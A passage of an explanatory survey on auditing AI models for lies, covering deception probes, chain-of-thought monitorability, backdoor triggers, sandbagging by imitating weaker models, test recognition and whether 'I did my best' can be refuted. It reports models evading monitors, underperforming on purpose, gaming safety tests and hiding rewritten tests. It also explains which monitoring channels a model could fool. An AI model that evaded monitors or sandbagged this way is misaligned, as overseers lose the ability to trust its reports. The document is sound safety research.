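| Apollo probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| "did you lie?" probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |

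The Apollo probe's balanced accuracy was barely better than guessing. But it ranked lies above honest statements about as well as the "did you lie?" probe, so much of its failure came from the threshold, which suited ordinary answers but evidently not these. Researchers who have labelled lies from the same model can adjust the threshold, but an auditor with such labels would have little need for the detector.

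To test whether the training or the subject of the lie caused the drop, the researchers gave an untrained Qwen model the gender secret in a system prompt. The unrelated questions (0.51) and the Apollo probe (0.50) failed here too, which suggests that they can't detect this kind of lie, whether it comes from training or a prompt. The "did you lie?" probe scored 0.85, so the training probably caused its drop on the trained organisms.

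The judge scored 0.82 on the organisms, but this is partly an artefact, because the researchers had kept only responses whose reasoning revealed the hidden belief, and the judge then read the same reasoning. The score measures how well the judge recognises a lie when the model has written down that it knows better. It is little evidence of how well the judge would detect lies that leave no trace in the reasoning. Even the written reasoning is imperfect evidence of belief, because the researchers had trained the organisms on reasoning of exactly this kind.

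### What the probes respond to

In the Apollo probe's training data, the sentences are the same and only the instructions differ, so the probe may simply learn to detect an instruction to deceive. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) describes a control that applied probes to inserted replies that stated no answer and so couldn't differ in honesty. The probes still distinguished which instruction the model had received.

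Von Klinski and colleagues tested the problem on role-play. They collected 8,916 responses from three models, which answered factual questions both as ordinary assistants and as one of 15 characters who reject the facts, including a flat-earther, a medieval physician and a Party member from *1984*. When they compared each character's false answer with the assistant's true one, most earlier probes had an AUROC between 0.86 and 0.94. But each false answer followed a character prompt and each true answer an assistant prompt, so a probe could succeed by recognising the prompt. The researchers therefore placed both answers after the character prompt and tested again. These are some of the results for Llama 3.3 70B:

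| Probe | AUROC, each answer after its own prompt | AUROC, both answers after the character prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe | 0.862 | 0.438 |
| "did you lie?" probe | 0.901 | 0.328 |
| probe trained on about 130,000 paired honest and dishonest replies | 0.906 | 0.901 |
| von Klinski and colleagues' new probe | 0.980 | 0.976 |

With an AUROC of 0.328, the "did you lie?" probe mostly treated the true answers as the lies. One might suspect that it had adopted the character's point of view, since a flat-earther who calls the Earth round is contradicting his own belief. The researchers tested this and two other explanations with questions on which truth conflicts with one other property:

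- *The character's belief.* A system prompt tells the model to play Nora, who privately believes that 7 × 6 = 13, without telling it to say so.
- *Likelihood.* The prompt contains examples in which wrong answers earn a reward, so that the model finds the next wrong answer more probable than the right one.
- *Compliance with instructions.* The prompt asks for the answer in square brackets. The true answer comes in round brackets and the false one in square brackets.

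On Llama, the "did you lie?" probe scored near-perfectly on belief (0.993) and likelihood (1.000), but only 0.141 on compliance. It seems to have treated disobedience as lying. All but one of the other earlier probes also scored below chance on compliance, and the exception ranked every answer backwards on belief. The Apollo probe also failed on likelihood, with 0.399. The character's belief caused errors less often, although it lowered two other probes' scores to between 0.62 and 0.64.

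A probe that confuses disobedience with lying would have a serious fault in practice. Suppose a manager tells the reviewer to keep its report upbeat. The probe might flag a reviewer that disobeys by truthfully reporting 14 passes, and miss one that complies by falsely reporting 18.

Von Klinski and colleagues trained their own probe partly on examples in which the system prompt demands the wrong answer, which forces the probe to separate truth from obedience. It scored perfectly on all three tests, but they had designed the training data with those tests in mind, so its score of 0.976 on the characters is better evidence that the method works. They tested only short exchanges, on models with at most 70 billion parameters, and they expect that other misleading properties remain. On Gemma 4 31B, the "did you lie?" probe passed all three tests almost perfectly but scored 0.171 when both answers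 followed the character prompt, and nobody has yet identified the cause.

Liars' Bench is a particularly clean test of whether a detector responds to what a model believes. It contains 72,863 honest and dishonest responses from four models, in seven datasets. In the hardest dataset, a model denies knowing the answer to a hazardous question that it has been shown to know. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) examines the cases where Llama 3.3 70B replied with exactly "I do not know the answer." This was a lie in 78 cases and true in 112. A language model that read the transcripts was the strongest detector on the benchmark as a whole, but it couldn't detect the lies in this dataset because nothing in the text shows what the answering model knows. The benchmark's standard probe did worse than chance on Llama's responses in this dataset, with an AUROC of 0.12.

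Al Zami and colleagues tried to measure directly whether a model knows the answer to a question. A reliable measure would be close to what an auditor needs, because it would distinguish a lie from an honest statement with the same wording. They gave the model 60 questions that it could answer and 60 that nobody could, such as questions about unrecorded details of real places, and wrote the same denial into its reply each time. They then subtracted the average activations for the unanswerable questions from those for the answerable ones. The difference gives a direction in the model's activations that should indicate whether it knows the answer, whatever words it uses. Scores along this direction separated lies from identically worded honest denials on two of the four models, narrowly on a third, and not on the fourth. At thresholds that flagged 1 percent of honest answers, none of the six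 detectors they evaluated caught more than 47 percent of the lies on any model.

Larger probes and more varied training data may help a lot. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) trained probes on 163,016 transcripts of 28 kinds. In most of them, a model gives a true or false answer and then truthfully or falsely says whether that answer was accurate. Their largest probe is a small neural network that reads six layers of the model and every token of the last exchange, whereas the Apollo probe reads a single layer. In one test, two model organisms gave the same denial of a hidden goal, but only one of them was lying. With the reasoning removed, the probe distinguished the lie from the true denial with an AUROC of 0.995.

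Hollinsworth and colleagues say that their probes are highly effective in the setting where Cooney and colleagues' probes failed. If so, the poor results on trained liars reflect the limits of small probes with narrow training data. Cooney and colleagues had already suggested reading more than one layer. But the 0.995 comes from one pairing of organisms, and the training transcripts are largely artificial. Cooney and colleagues also warn that a serious test would require training a model to evade the detectors, which their own tests did not do.

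### Chain of thought as evidence

In late 2025, Smith and colleagues wrote that models usually had to write out a complicated deception in order to carry it out. This gives a judge that reads the reasoning an advantage over a probe, but they expect this advantage to shrink as models become able to do more without writing, or learn to leave incriminating thoughts out. They also object to using the chain of thought as the only source of labels, because every lie that a model doesn't mention in its reasoning would then be labeled honest, and a detector that correctly flagged it would be counted as giving a false positive.

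OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, has more control over its chain of thought than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the model card as reporting a "substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability compared to previous models". When OpenAI pushed Astra to evade its monitors, the model could underperform on purpose without being detected, and it sometimes escaped notice during sabotage tasks.

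These findings come largely from tests in which the model was told to evade monitoring. OpenAI found no sign that Astra hides coded messages in its reasoning, and reports that Astra breaks safety and security restrictions less often than its predecessor. A better-behaved model would also have less misconduct to reveal, but that can't explain Astra's success at evading monitors when told to. OpenAI concludes that developers need ways to audit models beyond reading the chain of thought.

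So if the reasoning text gives the right number and the report then gives a wrong one, the auditor has strong evidence of a lie. An auditor can learn much less from unremarkable reasoning, and perhaps very little with a model like Astra.

### When lies are rare

Suppose that a detector catches 82 percent of lies and wrongly flags 18 percent of honest statements, for a balanced accuracy of 0.82, like the judge's. If 1 percent of 10,000 statements are lies, it flags 82 lies and 1,782 honest statements. The share of flagged statements that are lies is

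82 / (82 + 1,782) ≈ 4.4%

For half the flags to be right, the detector would have to keep catching 82 percent of lies while wrongly flagging only about 0.8 percent of honest statements.

Detectors usually catch fewer lies when researchers set a stricter threshold to reduce false alarms. *AgentDecept* (2026) tests agents under pressure to deceive, and its probe for falsified claims had an AUROC of 0.979. With the threshold set to flag 2 percent of neutral turns, the probe caught 56.8 percent of the runs that contained falsification. With the threshold set to flag 1 percent, it caught 18.9 percent. If the 56.8 and 2 percent rates held for single statements, and 1 percent of statements were lies, about 22 percent of the flags would be correct.

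Requiring a second detector to agree would also help, provided that the two made unrelated errors. If each detector flagged 82 percent of lies and 18 percent of honest statements, both would flag about 67 lies and 321 honest statements, so about 17 percent of the statements flagged by both would be lies. Two probes that both mistake disobedience for lying would do worse, because they would flag many of the same honest statements.

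Whether such numbers are good enough depends on what the auditor wants to use the detector for. Cooney and colleagues distinguish a weak hope for lie detectors from a strong one. Under the weak hope, a detector is one auditing tool among several and can be useful even if it responds to general misbehaviour rather than lying specifically. A flag that is right 4 percent of the time may be enough for this, since the auditor can use it to decide which logs to open first. A model may also have a harmful goal without being aware of it. It could then deny the goal honestly, so auditors have to look for the harmful behaviour even if they have a lie detector.

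Under the strong hope, a detector would support confident claims about what a model believes, for example that there is at least a 95 percent chance it does not believe it has a certain goal. A developer could then use that claim in an argument that the model is safe. This is attractive because a model carrying out a long and careful deception would probably need to know its own goal, and evidence of that knowledge would help distinguish a plan from an isolated mistake. Cooney and colleagues think current methods are far from achieving the strong hope, but they consider the weak hope plausible.

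A flag is more likely to be correct when the auditor already knows that the statement is false. Suppose that 30 percent of false test reports are lies and the rest are errors. Out of 1,000 false reports, the same detector would flag 246 of the 300 lies and 126 of the 700 errors, so about two thirds of its flags would be correct. It therefore makes sense to check the log first and use the lie detector only on reports that the log shows to be false.

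But this calculation assumes that the detector passes honest errors as readily as true statements, and few tests show whether it does. In the trivia test, Cooney and colleagues kept only questions that the model could answer, so the honest replies were generally true. A detector that flagged any false statement, whether or not the model believed it, could do well on such a test but would also flag every honest mistake. Pacchiardi and colleagues did check for this by inserting wrong answers as the replies of honest models, and their detector still gave a low probability of lying, but the models were from 2023. Before relying on a newer detector, an auditor could run it on cases where the reviewer misreported a count because somebody had given it a faulty log.

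## What testing from outside cannot show

An auditor who can't read a model's activations or reasoning must rely on black-box tests. These can show that a model misbehaves or that it can do a task. It is much harder to show that a model never misbehaves or that it lacks an ability. Two single-author preprints from 2026 give mathematical reasons for this. Srivastava studies misbehaviour that tests rarely trigger, and Mahran studies capable models that answer as weaker ones would.

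### Misbehaviour that tests rarely trigger

*Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) considers a model that is safe except on certain inputs, called triggers. The auditor doesn't know what the triggers are, and on all other inputs the model's output is the same as a safe model's. This can happen without any deception. One of Srivastava's examples is a self-driving car whose test data contain very little snow, but whose owner lives where it snows all the time.

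If triggers make up a share e of the test inputs, the arithmetic is the same as for spot checks. A 95 percent chance of hitting at least one trigger takes about 3/e random tests, or about 30,000 when e is 1 in 10,000. With 1,000 tests, the chance is only

1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^1,000 ≈ 9.5%

In a spot check, the auditor samples the same reports that people rely on, so a fault that doesn't appear in a large sample is probably rare. Test inputs come from a different source, so inputs that trigger a fault may be rare in the tests but common in real use, and the tests alone can't reveal this.

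Srivastava derives a lower bound on how wrong an auditor's estimate of the harm must be. Let u be the share of triggers in real use, and L the extra harm the model does on a trigger, on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose the auditor draws n tests at random from a fixed source. Then for any method of estimating the harm, there is a model (either the safe one or the unsafe one) on which the average error is at least

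(u × L / 4) × (1 − e)^n

The last factor is the chance that no test hits a trigger. Then both models give the same answers, and the auditor can only guess which one is under test. If the two are equally likely, the guess is wrong half the time. The true difference in harm between the models is u × L, and a wrong guess is off by at least half of that. Multiplying the two halves gives the quarter.

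Suppose triggers make up 1 in 10,000 test inputs but 20 percent of real ones, and the model does the maximum harm on each (L = 1). After 1,000 tests, the bound is 0.05 × 0.905, or about 4.5 percentage points. After 30,000 tests, it is about 0.25 percentage points.

An auditor can also choose each test in the light of earlier answers, as a cross-examiner does. For this adaptive testing, Srivastava's bound is

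(e × L / 4) × (1 − n × e)

In the proof, the triggers are scattered over all possible inputs as if at random, so each new question has the same chance e of hitting one, however cleverly the auditor chose it. Over n questions, the chance of a hit is at most n × e, which is only about 0.002 percentage points with the numbers above. This bound is so small because triggers scattered at random are, on average, as rare in real use as in tests, which is why the formula contains e in place of u. The unsafe model therefore does very little harm that the auditor could miss, so this result doesn't show that a skilled questioner could overlook a common danger.

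Srivastava has to add a secret key to reach that conclusion. In this version, real inputs carry a code that only someone with the key can produce, and the model misbehaves when the code is valid. An auditor without the key has almost no chance of guessing a valid code, so the model could misbehave on every real input without ever doing so in a test. This is a deliberate backdoor, and it relies on standard but unproven assumptions from cryptography.

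Srivastava notes that the worst-case bounds don't imply that ordinary trained models have hidden triggers. The fixed bound also assumes that the auditor has no inputs from real use. If 20 percent of real inputs contained triggers, a random sample of 14 would include at least one trigger about 96 percent of the time. The developer may be able to supply such a sample, but an outside auditor often can't get one, and none exists before release.

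Auditors can also search for triggers deliberately. OpenAI combines fixed tests with monitoring and with auditing agents that look for misbehaviour, because it wants to know how models behave in "far more situations than we can ever test" (quoted in РБК-Украина's *OpenAI обнаружила слепую зону безопасности ИИ*, 2026). According to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), these agents found models that used other people's credentials and fabricated records. A directed search can find triggers that random tests would miss, but it doesn't show how often those triggers occur in real use.

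Srivastava also gives a more hopeful result for white-box tests. It assumes that the auditor has samples of real inputs and a probe that recognises triggers better than chance, with known error rates. The probe's quality is

γ = share of triggers flagged + share of other inputs passed − 1

This is twice the balanced accuracy, minus 1, and the number of samples needed grows as 1/γ². By the standard inequality that Srivastava uses, estimating the share of triggers to within 5 points with 95 percent confidence takes about 740 samples with a perfect probe. With a balanced accuracy of 0.65, which the "did you lie?" probe reached on trained lies, it would take about 8,200, and with the Apollo probe's 0.52, about 460,000. (Those probes look for lies, not triggers, so the comparison only gives a sense of scale.)

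This result may not add much, because an auditor who can grade the model's outputs on real inputs could estimate the harm directly from about 740 of them, without any probe. The proof also contains a mistake in the step that estimates the harm per trigger. If a probe is right 90 percent of the time on both triggers and other inputs, triggers make up 10 percent of inputs, and the harm is 1 on triggers and 0 elsewhere, the paper's formula gives a harm per trigger of 0.56 instead of 1. The paper's sample size for estimating total harm is therefore unreliable.

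### Imitating a weaker model

In *What Lies Beyond Perception*, Mahran (2026) puts two inputs in the same group if a system can't tell them apart. These groups together form the system's *partition* of the inputs. Mahran assumes that a reply depends only on the input's group, so the system gives the same reply to every input in a group and carries no memory from one test to the next.

In Mahran's example, the inputs are worked solutions to a problem. Each has valid or flawed reasoning and a final answer from 0 to 9, so there are 20 possible solutions. The examiner reads only the final answer, which gives it ten groups, each with one valid and one flawed solution. It sends a solution to a model and accepts any reply that looks the same to it, meaning any solution with the same final answer. Four models take the test:

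| Model | What it reads | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A | the reasoning and the answer, but always replies with a valid solution | passes on all 20 |
| B | the answer only, and always replies with a valid solution | passes on all 20 |
| C | the answer only, and mistakes 8 for 3 | fails on a 3 or an 8 |
| D | the reasoning and the answer, but mistakes 8 for 3 | fails on a 3 or an 8 |

Model C can't avoid failing, because it gives the same reply to a valid solution ending in 3 and a valid solution ending in 8, and that reply can't match both. If it replied at random, its chance of passing on both would be at most 1/4, or 1/4^m if the examiner sent each one m times. Model A can avoid failing by not using its ability to tell valid reasoning from flawed. Its replies are identical to model B's, so the examiner can't detect that ability from them.

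The same argument works for any strong model that can distinguish everything a weaker one can, and perhaps more. Write S(x) for the group that input x belongs to for the strong model, and W(x) for its group for the weak one. Each of the strong model's groups lies inside one of the weak model's, so there is a rule h that converts one into the other:

W(x) = h(S(x))

If the weak model's reply is r(W(x)), the strong model can give the same reply by computing r(h(S(x))). The two models then agree on every input, so they produce the same transcript however many questions the auditor asks. No method that uses only the transcript can determine which model wrote it, however expert the grader.

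Harder questions don't help, because the strong model also answers those as the weak one would. So if a developer argues that a model can't help build a weapon because it failed every relevant test, the developer is assuming that the model tried. A corollary extends this result to what models say about their own abilities. In one auditing game, models defeated the testers by imitating weaker ones.

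In practice, the strong model may well imitate the weak one imperfectly. It might get a question wrong that the weak model always gets right, and an auditor who noticed would know that this wasn't the weak model. But that alone would not be evidence of concealment because, as Mahran points out, any pattern of answers could come from some honest system with that mix of strengths and weaknesses. To infer that the model intends to hide something, the auditor needs independent evidence of how honest weak models behave.

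A test for concealment can give backwards results. An examiner that treated failure as a sign of hidden ability would flag models C and D, which are making honest mistakes, and clear model A. Researchers testing such a detector should include honestly weak models, because otherwise a detector that flags every poor performance would appear to work.

The theorem shows only that a suitable way of replying exists. A real model might not be able to find or compute it. The strong model would have to predict which mistakes the weak one makes, which may be harder than answering correctly. But an agent that could call the weaker model could easily reproduce its mistakes by forwarding every question and returning the answers unchanged.

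The theory fits real models even less well for bluffing. Mahran acknowledges that a model able to copy its prompt word for word counts as distinguishing every input from every other. Most language models can do this, at least with short prompts, so the theorem, taken literally, implies that a small model could imitate a much more capable one. It can't, because it can't work out the answers. Bluffing is hard for language models mainly because of the computation it requires, which the theory leaves out.

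The theory also doesn't cover memory. It applies to an ordinary conversation if everything said so far counts as one input, but not to an agent that keeps notes between tasks. The conclusion about exact imitation still holds for such an agent, because identical transcripts can't be told apart, however the models produced them. But the conclusion about model C no longer holds, because a model with memory can answer the same question differently the second time.

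### When another observer helps

Adding another observer increases what the auditor can distinguish only if the new observer separates at least one pair of inputs that the existing observers all treat as the same. In Mahran's example, an examiner that reads only the reasoning would meet this condition. Together, the two examiners could distinguish all 20 solutions, so a model that always replied with a valid solution would now fail on every flawed one. They still couldn't tell model A from model B, because both models would fail on the same solutions.

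A second copy of the same reviewer draws the same distinctions as the first, so it doesn't meet the condition. It may still help average out random errors, which the theory doesn't cover. Two mediocre reviewers with different blind spots can together draw more distinctions than one good reviewer.

Mahran applies the same idea to an auditor who reads several sources, or *channels*, one of which the model controls. Suppose the channels are a coding agent's own report and two logs it can't alter, which record the test program's exit code and any changes to the test files.

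| What happened | Exit code | File log | Honest report |
|---|---|---|---|
| the original tests passed | success | no changes | "the tests passed" |
| the tests passed after the agent rewrote them | success | test files changed | "the tests passed after I rewrote them" |
| the original tests failed | failure | no changes | "the tests failed" |

If the auditor has only the report and the exit code, the agent can't pass off a failure as a success, because the exit code would show the failure. But it can hide that it rewrote the tests, since the exit code is the same either way. If the auditor also has the file log, the agent can't hide the rewriting either.

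In general, a model can make its situation look like another if and only if every channel outside its control gives the same reading in both situations and the channel it controls gives different readings. The model then only has to write the report that would be honest in the other situation. If any outside channel differs, the false report produces a combination of readings that no real situation would give.

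This holds only if the auditor compares the channels and if the model can't affect the others. A chain of thought fails the second requirement, because the model writes it along with the answer. An activation probe may meet it, to the extent that the model can't shape its own activations.

### Models that recognise tests

Srivastava's fixed bound is most worrying when triggers are rare in tests but common in real use. A model that recognises tests could create this situation, because its trigger could be the absence of any sign of a test. Recognising tests also matters for imitation. On Mahran's assumptions, a model that can't tell a test from real use must behave the same way in both, so it can hide an ability in tests only by not using it in real use either.

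Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, showed 12 models 746 transcripts and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. The models' AUROC ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and in each of the three commercial families the newest model scored highest. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, reports that Chinese models went from almost no recognition of tests to nearly the level of American models in a few months. But Li and colleagues measured only how well models can tell tests from real use when asked. They didn't test whether models consider the question unprompted or answer it honestly.

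Models often don't mention that they have recognised a test. Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, cite results from the UK's AI Security Institute on two Claude models. When asked afterwards, Opus 4.5 identified 12.5 percent of tests and Opus 4.6 identified 45.5 percent. Yet Opus 4.6 brought it up unprompted in 2.3 percent of cases, compared with 11.0 percent for Opus 4.5. Low rates of unprompted mention are therefore hard to interpret. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026), for example, 11 of 15 models mentioned recognising a test at a rate below 5 percent in every condition, but some of them may have recognised the tests without saying so.

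Looking inside the model doesn't yet solve this. Donnelly and colleagues trained a Qwen model to add the symbol § to its reply when it took a prompt for a test, and not to mention testing in its reasoning. None of the ten probes and two other kinds of method they tried could reliably predict the symbol from the model's activations. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that probes could separate test prompts from real-use prompts in all six models it covers, with an AUROC above 0.7. That task is easier, because a probe can pick up differences between the two sets of prompts whether or not the model took a given prompt for a test.

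The evidence is mixed on whether models behave differently when they recognise a test. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, a post on the forum LessWrong, peralice (2026) describes a task that tempts models to cheat. Adding one line saying that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour cut the cheating rate of Anthropic's Fable 5.2 from 34 to 7 percent, but that of Fable 5.1 only from 57 to 53 percent. The author calls the results very tentative. They cover a single task, and the models were told about the test instead of working it out themselves.

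According to Infobae, OpenAI researchers Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen found a difference in the opposite direction when they compared how well six models respected warnings in a test and in similar real programming work. All six did worse in the test, by 10 to 37 percentage points, although they mentioned being tested in 57 to 84 percent of test cases and at most 24 percent of real ones. Their performance depended on what they thought the test measured. They succeeded in 61 percent of attempts where they correctly guessed that it measured respect for warnings, but in only 23 percent where they thought it measured resistance to malicious instructions. The test and real cases matched only approximately, but the study suggests that recognizing a test can make a model look worse than it is.

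An evaluator can also be unable to reach a verdict when a model appears to have recognised the test. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites an outside evaluator that declined to issue an alignment assessment for this reason.

To keep e as low as 1 in 10,000 by this route, a model would have to treat almost every test as a test. Opus 4.6 identified fewer than half when asked. If it misbehaved whenever it failed to recognise a test, it would misbehave in more than half the tests, and an auditor would notice almost immediately. A more cautious model could treat every doubtful case as a test, but it would then also behave well in many real cases, which lowers u. According to Infobae, OpenAI thinks each generation of models is better at recognising tests. As recognition improves, a model could keep e low while behaving well in fewer real cases.

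## Why a claim of doing one's best is hard to refute

A model can answer exam questions as a weaker model would and then claim that it did its best. Its score can't disprove the claim, because a weaker model could get the same score and make the same claim truthfully. Before testing the claim, an auditor has to settle what it means, because "I did my best" can mean at least three different things.

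### Three meanings

Suppose the model scored 42 out of 100.

| What "I did my best" may mean | Observation that would count against it | What that observation leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| no better result was within my ability | the same model scores much higher on the same exam under comparable conditions | why the first score was lower |
| I made a full effort | the transcript shows the model stopping early, skipping obvious checks or planning to fail | whether more effort would have helped |
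| I meant well | the model's effort drops whenever success would bring a consequence it has a reason to avoid | whether some other purpose explains the same pattern |

Each claim can be true when the others are false. A model that works hard with a poor method when it knows a better one has made a full effort but could have done better. A model that gives up after one question on an exam far beyond its ability has made little effort, even though it could not have scored higher. A model can also hold back while meaning well, for example if it finds a note in its files suggesting that the developer wants a score below 50 and tries to help by aiming for one.

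Some of a language model's effort is visible. The model does a similar amount of computation for each token, so it mostly increases its effort by writing more reasoning, making more attempts or checking more of its work. If it had a budget of 50,000 tokens, used 3,000 and left 40 questions blank, that would be strong evidence that it didn't do its best. Using all 50,000 would be only weak evidence that it did, since a model can fill pages with reasoning that doesn't help.

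Good intentions are harder to test because they fit almost any behaviour. In *Conjectures and Refutations* (1963), the philosopher Karl Popper makes a similar complaint about Alfred Adler's psychology, which traced much of human conduct to feelings of inferiority. Popper imagines one man who pushes a child into the water to drown it and another who gives his life trying to save the child. Adler's theory explains both equally well, since each man may have needed to prove to himself that he dared to act. Similarly, a reviewer that inflates a grade may have meant to be kind, and one that marks too harshly may have meant to help the author improve. To test "I meant well", an auditor has to name a specific bad purpose beforehand, such as avoiding retraining, and see whether the model's effort changes when that purpose no longer applies.

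### The argument that no result counts against the claim

The case for thinking that nobody can audit a best-effort claim has three premises:

1. An auditor can check a claim only if some obtainable observation would count against it.
2. A poor result fits low ability, bad luck, a thin budget and holding back equally well.
3. The auditor has no independent measure of the model's ability.

An auditor can't check a claim of best effort if a poor result fits every explanation and nothing else shows what the model could have done, because then no result counts against the claim. This applies most directly to the claim about ability, since a transcript may contain evidence about effort that the score does not.

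The requirement that something could count against a claim is close to Popper's criterion of *falsifiability*. In *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, first published in German in 1934, he calls a statement empirical only if it conflicts with some possible observation. "It will rain here tomorrow" meets this criterion, but "it will rain or not rain here tomorrow" doesn't, because no weather could contradict it. Popper wanted to separate empirical science from other kinds of thought, and he didn't regard unfalsifiable statements as false or meaningless. A best-effort claim that nobody can refute may well be true, but an auditor who couldn't detect that it was false shouldn't give the model credit for making it.

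Auditors can often measure a model's ability, contrary to the premise that they can't. They can repeat the exam with a different prompt or after lightly training the model, which researchers call *elicitation*. The model may do much better, which gives the auditors a second score to compare with the first. Mahran's theorem on imitation doesn't rule this out, because a real model may imitate a weaker one imperfectly, and training changes the model.

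A poor result also doesn't fit every explanation equally well, and how much it favors one depends on what the auditor knows about the model's ability. Suppose a strong model would score below 50 in 5 percent of runs if it tried, and in 60 percent if it was inclined to hold back. A score below 50 is then 12 times as likely from a strong model that is inclined to hold back as from one that tries. For a weak model, the figures might be 95 and 97 percent, so the auditor would learn almost nothing from a low score about whether the model was inclined to hold back. An auditor who doesn't know whether the model is strong or weak can't tell which comparison applies.

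A model's pattern of errors can be evidence that it isn't doing its best, even without an estimate of its ability. A model guessing on a multiple-choice exam should still get some answers right. If its score is too far below chance to be bad luck, it must have some information about which answers are right.

So an auditor who has only a total score cannot refute the argument. Many readers of a benchmark table are in this position, but a developer with access to the model can rerun the exam.

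### What one better score proves

The claim that no better result was within the model's ability covers every comparable attempt. Let s be the score the model got, C the set of conditions that count as comparable, and A(c) the model's average score under condition c. The claim is then

A(c) ≤ s for every c in C

Popper pointed out that a single example can refute a claim about every case or prove a claim that something exists. One white raven refutes "all ravens are black" and proves "there is a white raven", but a failed search for one settles neither claim, because nobody can search the whole world. The best-effort claim is about every condition, while the accusation that a better result was possible is a claim that something exists. Finding one condition under which the model reliably does better therefore refutes the best-effort claim and proves the accusation.

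The strength of a best-effort claim depends on which conditions C includes. If C contains only the original prompt, the claim means only that the model did about as well as it usually does with that prompt. If C contains every possible prompt, including ones that give the answers, the claim is false for almost any model that makes a mistake. An auditor should therefore set the conditions before the retest, for example by allowing different wording and encouragement but no new facts or tools and no extra tokens.

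Suppose the model scores 71 under one of these conditions. If its answers to different questions are independent, the standard error of the difference between the two scores is about

√(0.42 × 0.58 / 100 + 0.71 × 0.29 / 100) ≈ 0.067

or 6.7 points. The gap of 29 points is more than four times that, so chance is a poor explanation. With a smaller gap, or after trying dozens of prompts and keeping the best result, the auditor would need to repeat the test. Popper likewise required a reproducible effect before he would treat a theory as falsified, because a single stray observation may be a fluke.

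Failed attempts to get a better score never prove the best-effort claim. They can make it more probable, but by how much depends on how well the method works on models that really are holding back. Suppose the auditor initially gives a 20 percent probability to holding back, and the method reveals hidden ability in 80 percent of such cases. After one failed attempt, the probability falls to

(0.2 × 0.2) / (0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8) ≈ 5%

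If the method worked on 10 percent of such models, the probability would fall only to about 18 percent. Prompting would never work against a model that perfectly imitates a weaker one under every prompt, so failed attempts should leave the auditor's opinion unchanged.

### Excuses that can be tested

Even a reproducible jump from 42 to 71 may not end the dispute, because the model or its developer can explain it away. Popper thought people can always save a theory by adding an assumption. He proposed accepting an added assumption only if it makes the theory easier to test, and he called assumptions that merely protect a theory *ad hoc*. One of his examples was the idea that objects shrink as they move, which physicists introduced after failing to detect the Earth's motion through a supposed medium for light. Popper first wrote that this assumption had no testable consequences. He later accepted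 a correction that it did, but still thought it less testable than Einstein's theory. Whether an explanation is ad hoc is therefore a matter of degree.

His rule works well for excuses about effort:

| Excuse for the difference between the scores | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| the first run was unlucky | repeated runs with the original prompt average well above 42 |
| the budget was too small | a larger budget raises the score with the original prompt |
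| the new prompt supplied missing information | the same information raises the score without the new wording or encouragement |
| the extra training taught the model the subject | the same training helps a comparable model that really lacks the ability about as much |
| something was wrong that day | nothing specific |

An auditor should take the first four excuses seriously and test them, because each implies a prediction that would weaken the defence if it failed. The last excuse doesn't imply anything an auditor could check.

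Training also makes it unclear what "my ability" refers to. Mahran notes that an auditor can define the system in two ways. If the system is the bare model, a new prompt is only another input, so a better answer shows what the same system could already do. If the system includes its prompt and tools, changing the prompt produces a different system. Training changes the weights, so it produces a different system under either definition. A developer could therefore insist that the original system did its best and that the 71 belongs to a different one.

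This objection has some force when the retest involved further training, because the model may have learnt the material then. It is mostly irrelevant when only the prompt changed, because someone who asks whether a model can help build a weapon wants to know what its users could get from it, and users can choose their own prompts. An auditor can prevent the dispute by stating at the start whether the claim is about the weights or the complete product.

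A determined defender of a claim can always add another excuse. Popper therefore treated falsifiability as partly a matter of how people agree to behave, because they have to decide in advance which results would make them give up a claim. For a claim of best effort, they have to specify the retest, the margin that would count against the claim, and the acceptable excuses before anyone sees the retest score.

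### "I can" and "I cannot"

A claim that no better result was possible is a claim of inability, which is harder to refute than a claim of ability. Mahran proves this for claims about telling two things apart.

Suppose the reviewer claims it can distinguish original test files from rewritten ones. The auditor shows it 20 files, half of them rewritten. If the reviewer can't tell them apart and guesses on each, its chance of labelling all 20 correctly is 1/2^20, or about one in a million. In Mahran's simpler setting, where models don't guess at random, the reviewer is certain to mislabel one file of any pair it confuses. A test that covers the right cases will therefore almost certainly expose a false claim of ability.

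If the reviewer says it can't distinguish the files and then labels about half of them correctly, it may be honestly unable to tell them apart, or it may have recognised every file and mislabelled half on purpose. Mahran's proof starts with a model that can tell two inputs apart and constructs a second model that is identical except that it can't. The first model can copy the second's behaviour exactly, so no behavioural test can refute its claim of inability.

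A reviewer that says it can distinguish the files and then fails the test may have failed deliberately, so the auditor learns only that either the claim was false or the reviewer didn't try. But a reviewer that wants people to believe this claim has a strong reason to pass. A reviewer's claim that it can't distinguish the files can also be refuted, if the reviewer fails to hide its ability and labels all 20 correctly.

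Sincerity doesn't fully solve the problem either. Mahran also shows that a system can't discover from its own perceptions which differences it is missing, because two inputs that it confuses look identical to it. A reviewer that has never noticed the difference between original and rewritten tests won't think to mention it. An honest model can report tasks it has failed, but those failures are an incomplete guide to its limits. It can also underestimate itself, for example if it has never tried the method that would have raised its score to 71. If it then said "I did my best", the claim would be false in the first sense, but the model wouldn't be lying.

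### Hidden effort in economics and law

Employers face a similar problem when they see what a worker produced but not how hard the worker tried. Economists call this *hidden action*. Bengt Holmström analysed it in *Moral Hazard and Observability*, a paper from 1979. In his model, the result x depends on the worker's effort a and on luck, and the employer can base pay s(x) only on the result. The employer knows how likely each result is at each level of effort. For an employer who doesn't mind risk, the best payment rule satisfies

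1 / u′(s(x)) = λ + μ × f_a(x, a) / f(x, a)

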